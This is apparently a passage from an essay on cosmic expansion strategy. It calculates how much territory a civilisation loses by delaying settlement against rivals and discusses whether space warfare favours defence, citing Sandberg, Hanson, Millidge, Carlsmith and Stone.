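A civilisation might also want to spend a long time deciding what it values before it expands. If it has no rivals, waiting would barely reduce the volume of space it can reach. Sandberg puts the furthest distance that anything can now reach at 4.71 billion parsecs, or about 15 billion light-years. Each year of waiting shortens that distance by about one light-year, which shrinks the reachable volume by roughly one part in five billion. A thousand years of reflection would shrink it by about one part in five million, and a million years by about 0.02%.

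With a rival, the cost depends mainly on how far away the rival lives. Suppose two civilisations are D light-years apart and expand at nearly the speed of light, and one starts d years after the other. In the long run the late starter gets a share of

(1 − d/D)/2

of the territory, or nothing if d is larger than D, because its rival arrives before it has left home. This again ignores the expansion of the universe.

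| Distance between rivals | One year late | Ten years late | A thousand years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 light-years | 49.95% | 49.5% | 0% |
| 1 million light-years | almost 50% | almost 50% | 49.95% |

A civilisation whose nearest rival is in another galaxy can spend centuries reflecting and lose almost nothing. But if two factions start from the same planet and travel at the same speed, the one that leaves second will, barring luck, find every site worth settling already occupied.

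The late faction's best hope is to build faster probes. If the early faction travels at speed v₁ and the late one at v₂, the late one arrives first at a target L light-years away when

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

Raising the speed from 80% to 90% of the speed of light would make up for the following delays.

| Target | Delay that faster probes make up |
|---|---|
| a star 10 light-years away | 1.4 years |
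| a star 1,000 light-years away | 139 years |
| the far side of the galaxy, 100,000 light-years away | about 14,000 years |
| the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away | about 350,000 years |

A reflective faction would thus lose the nearby stars, but it could still reach distant galaxies first if its later ships were faster, because they would have more distance in which to overtake. Over very large distances, even a tiny gain in speed is worth waiting for. Sandberg calculates that for a target a billion light-years away, a gain of one billionth of the speed of light justifies a year's delay.

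The early faction can respond, however, by using the stars it has already taken. In Sandberg's example, one group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to reach a star 200 light-years away in 240 years. Its rival's slower probes would need 361 years to fly there directly. If the rival first gathers resources from nearby stars and then launches much faster probes, it arrives after 214 years. It has to gather for at least seven years and no more than 40. This option is open to whoever holds the nearby stars, which will usually be the faction that left first.

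Technology could also stop improving, and once neither side can build faster probes, neither can make up for a late start. Sandberg expects rational groups to delay their launch until their technology is mature, because later probes would overtake early ones. The delay would give everyone some time to think, but it would also tempt the weaker group to launch early and in secret, since it would lose an open race between equally advanced rivals.

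### Whether settlers can keep what they reach

The scenario so far assumes that the first settlers to arrive keep their territory. This requires defence dominance, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it. If attackers have the advantage, the Eudaimonians can't safely stop racing once they have reached the last galaxy, because they may need all their resources for weapons.

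Hanson and Sandberg both assume that settlers can hold what they have. Hanson argues that sending seeds takes so many resources that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would use up more than it was worth. Sandberg adds that defenders could destroy their own resources rather than surrender them, leaving an invader with a net loss. This threat would deter an invader who wanted to use the resources, but not one with locust-like values, which would be happy to see them destroyed.

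Beren Millidge considers war between galaxies in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. He assumes that both sides are equally capable and wary, and that neither can travel faster than light. On these assumptions, an attacker would have to use far more mass and energy than the defender. The attacker would be extremely unlikely to wipe out a prepared civilisation, though it might cripple a careless one.

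Distance favours the defender. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and a laser beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. By then, a habitat that changes course at random could be far from where the attacker aimed. A missile can steer towards its target, but at 90% of the speed of light it arrives nearly 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender only needs to deflect it. A sideways push of one metre per second, a thousand years before impact, makes the missile miss by more than 30 million kilometres unless it has the fuel to correct its course.

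These advantages are much weaker inside a solar system, where light takes hours rather than millions of years to travel between enemies. Any contest over space would begin there, so a cautious faction could lose before distance could protect it.

One reader commenting on Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that space combat favours defence in most respects, and concluded that leaving locust-like agents completely unchecked might lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is more doubtful. He says he isn't an expert on the physics, but he is surprised by how often people tell him they are confident that defence will win.

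An 80% chance that defence has the advantage also does not imply an expected loss of only 20%, because defence protects whoever arrives first. Suppose locust-like agents would be first to reach 30% of all territory, and would take the rest if attack had the advantage. The expected loss is then 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 100%, or 44%. A defensive advantage helps good values only to the extent that people who hold them can keep up in the race to settle space.

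According to the same discussion, defence could fail in two ways. The most efficient large structures might be unable to dodge attacks, so a safe civilisation would have to do without them. Attackers might also find a way to set off a destructive chain reaction. The most extreme example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The reader who gave the 80% estimate thought there was roughly a 40% chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay, but left it out of the definition of defence dominance because triggering it would gain nobody any resources.

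Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that dangers of this kind become almost inevitable as independent settlements multiply. If each of a million settlements had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing such a disaster each year, the chance of at least one within a thousand years would be 63%. Stone thinks only a very widespread and effective system of government could prevent this. One settlement's restraint would remove only a millionth of the danger.

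Strong defences would make such a government harder to establish after people had spread out. Another reader of Carlsmith's talk notes that people may never be able to reverse a launch. If attack is easier than defence, the descendants of one civilisation could go to war with each other. If defence is easier, nobody could stop a distant colony from making its inhabitants suffer. A cautious civilisation would therefore want to agree on rules before the first probes left, but that is also when a rival would gain the most by launching without waiting.
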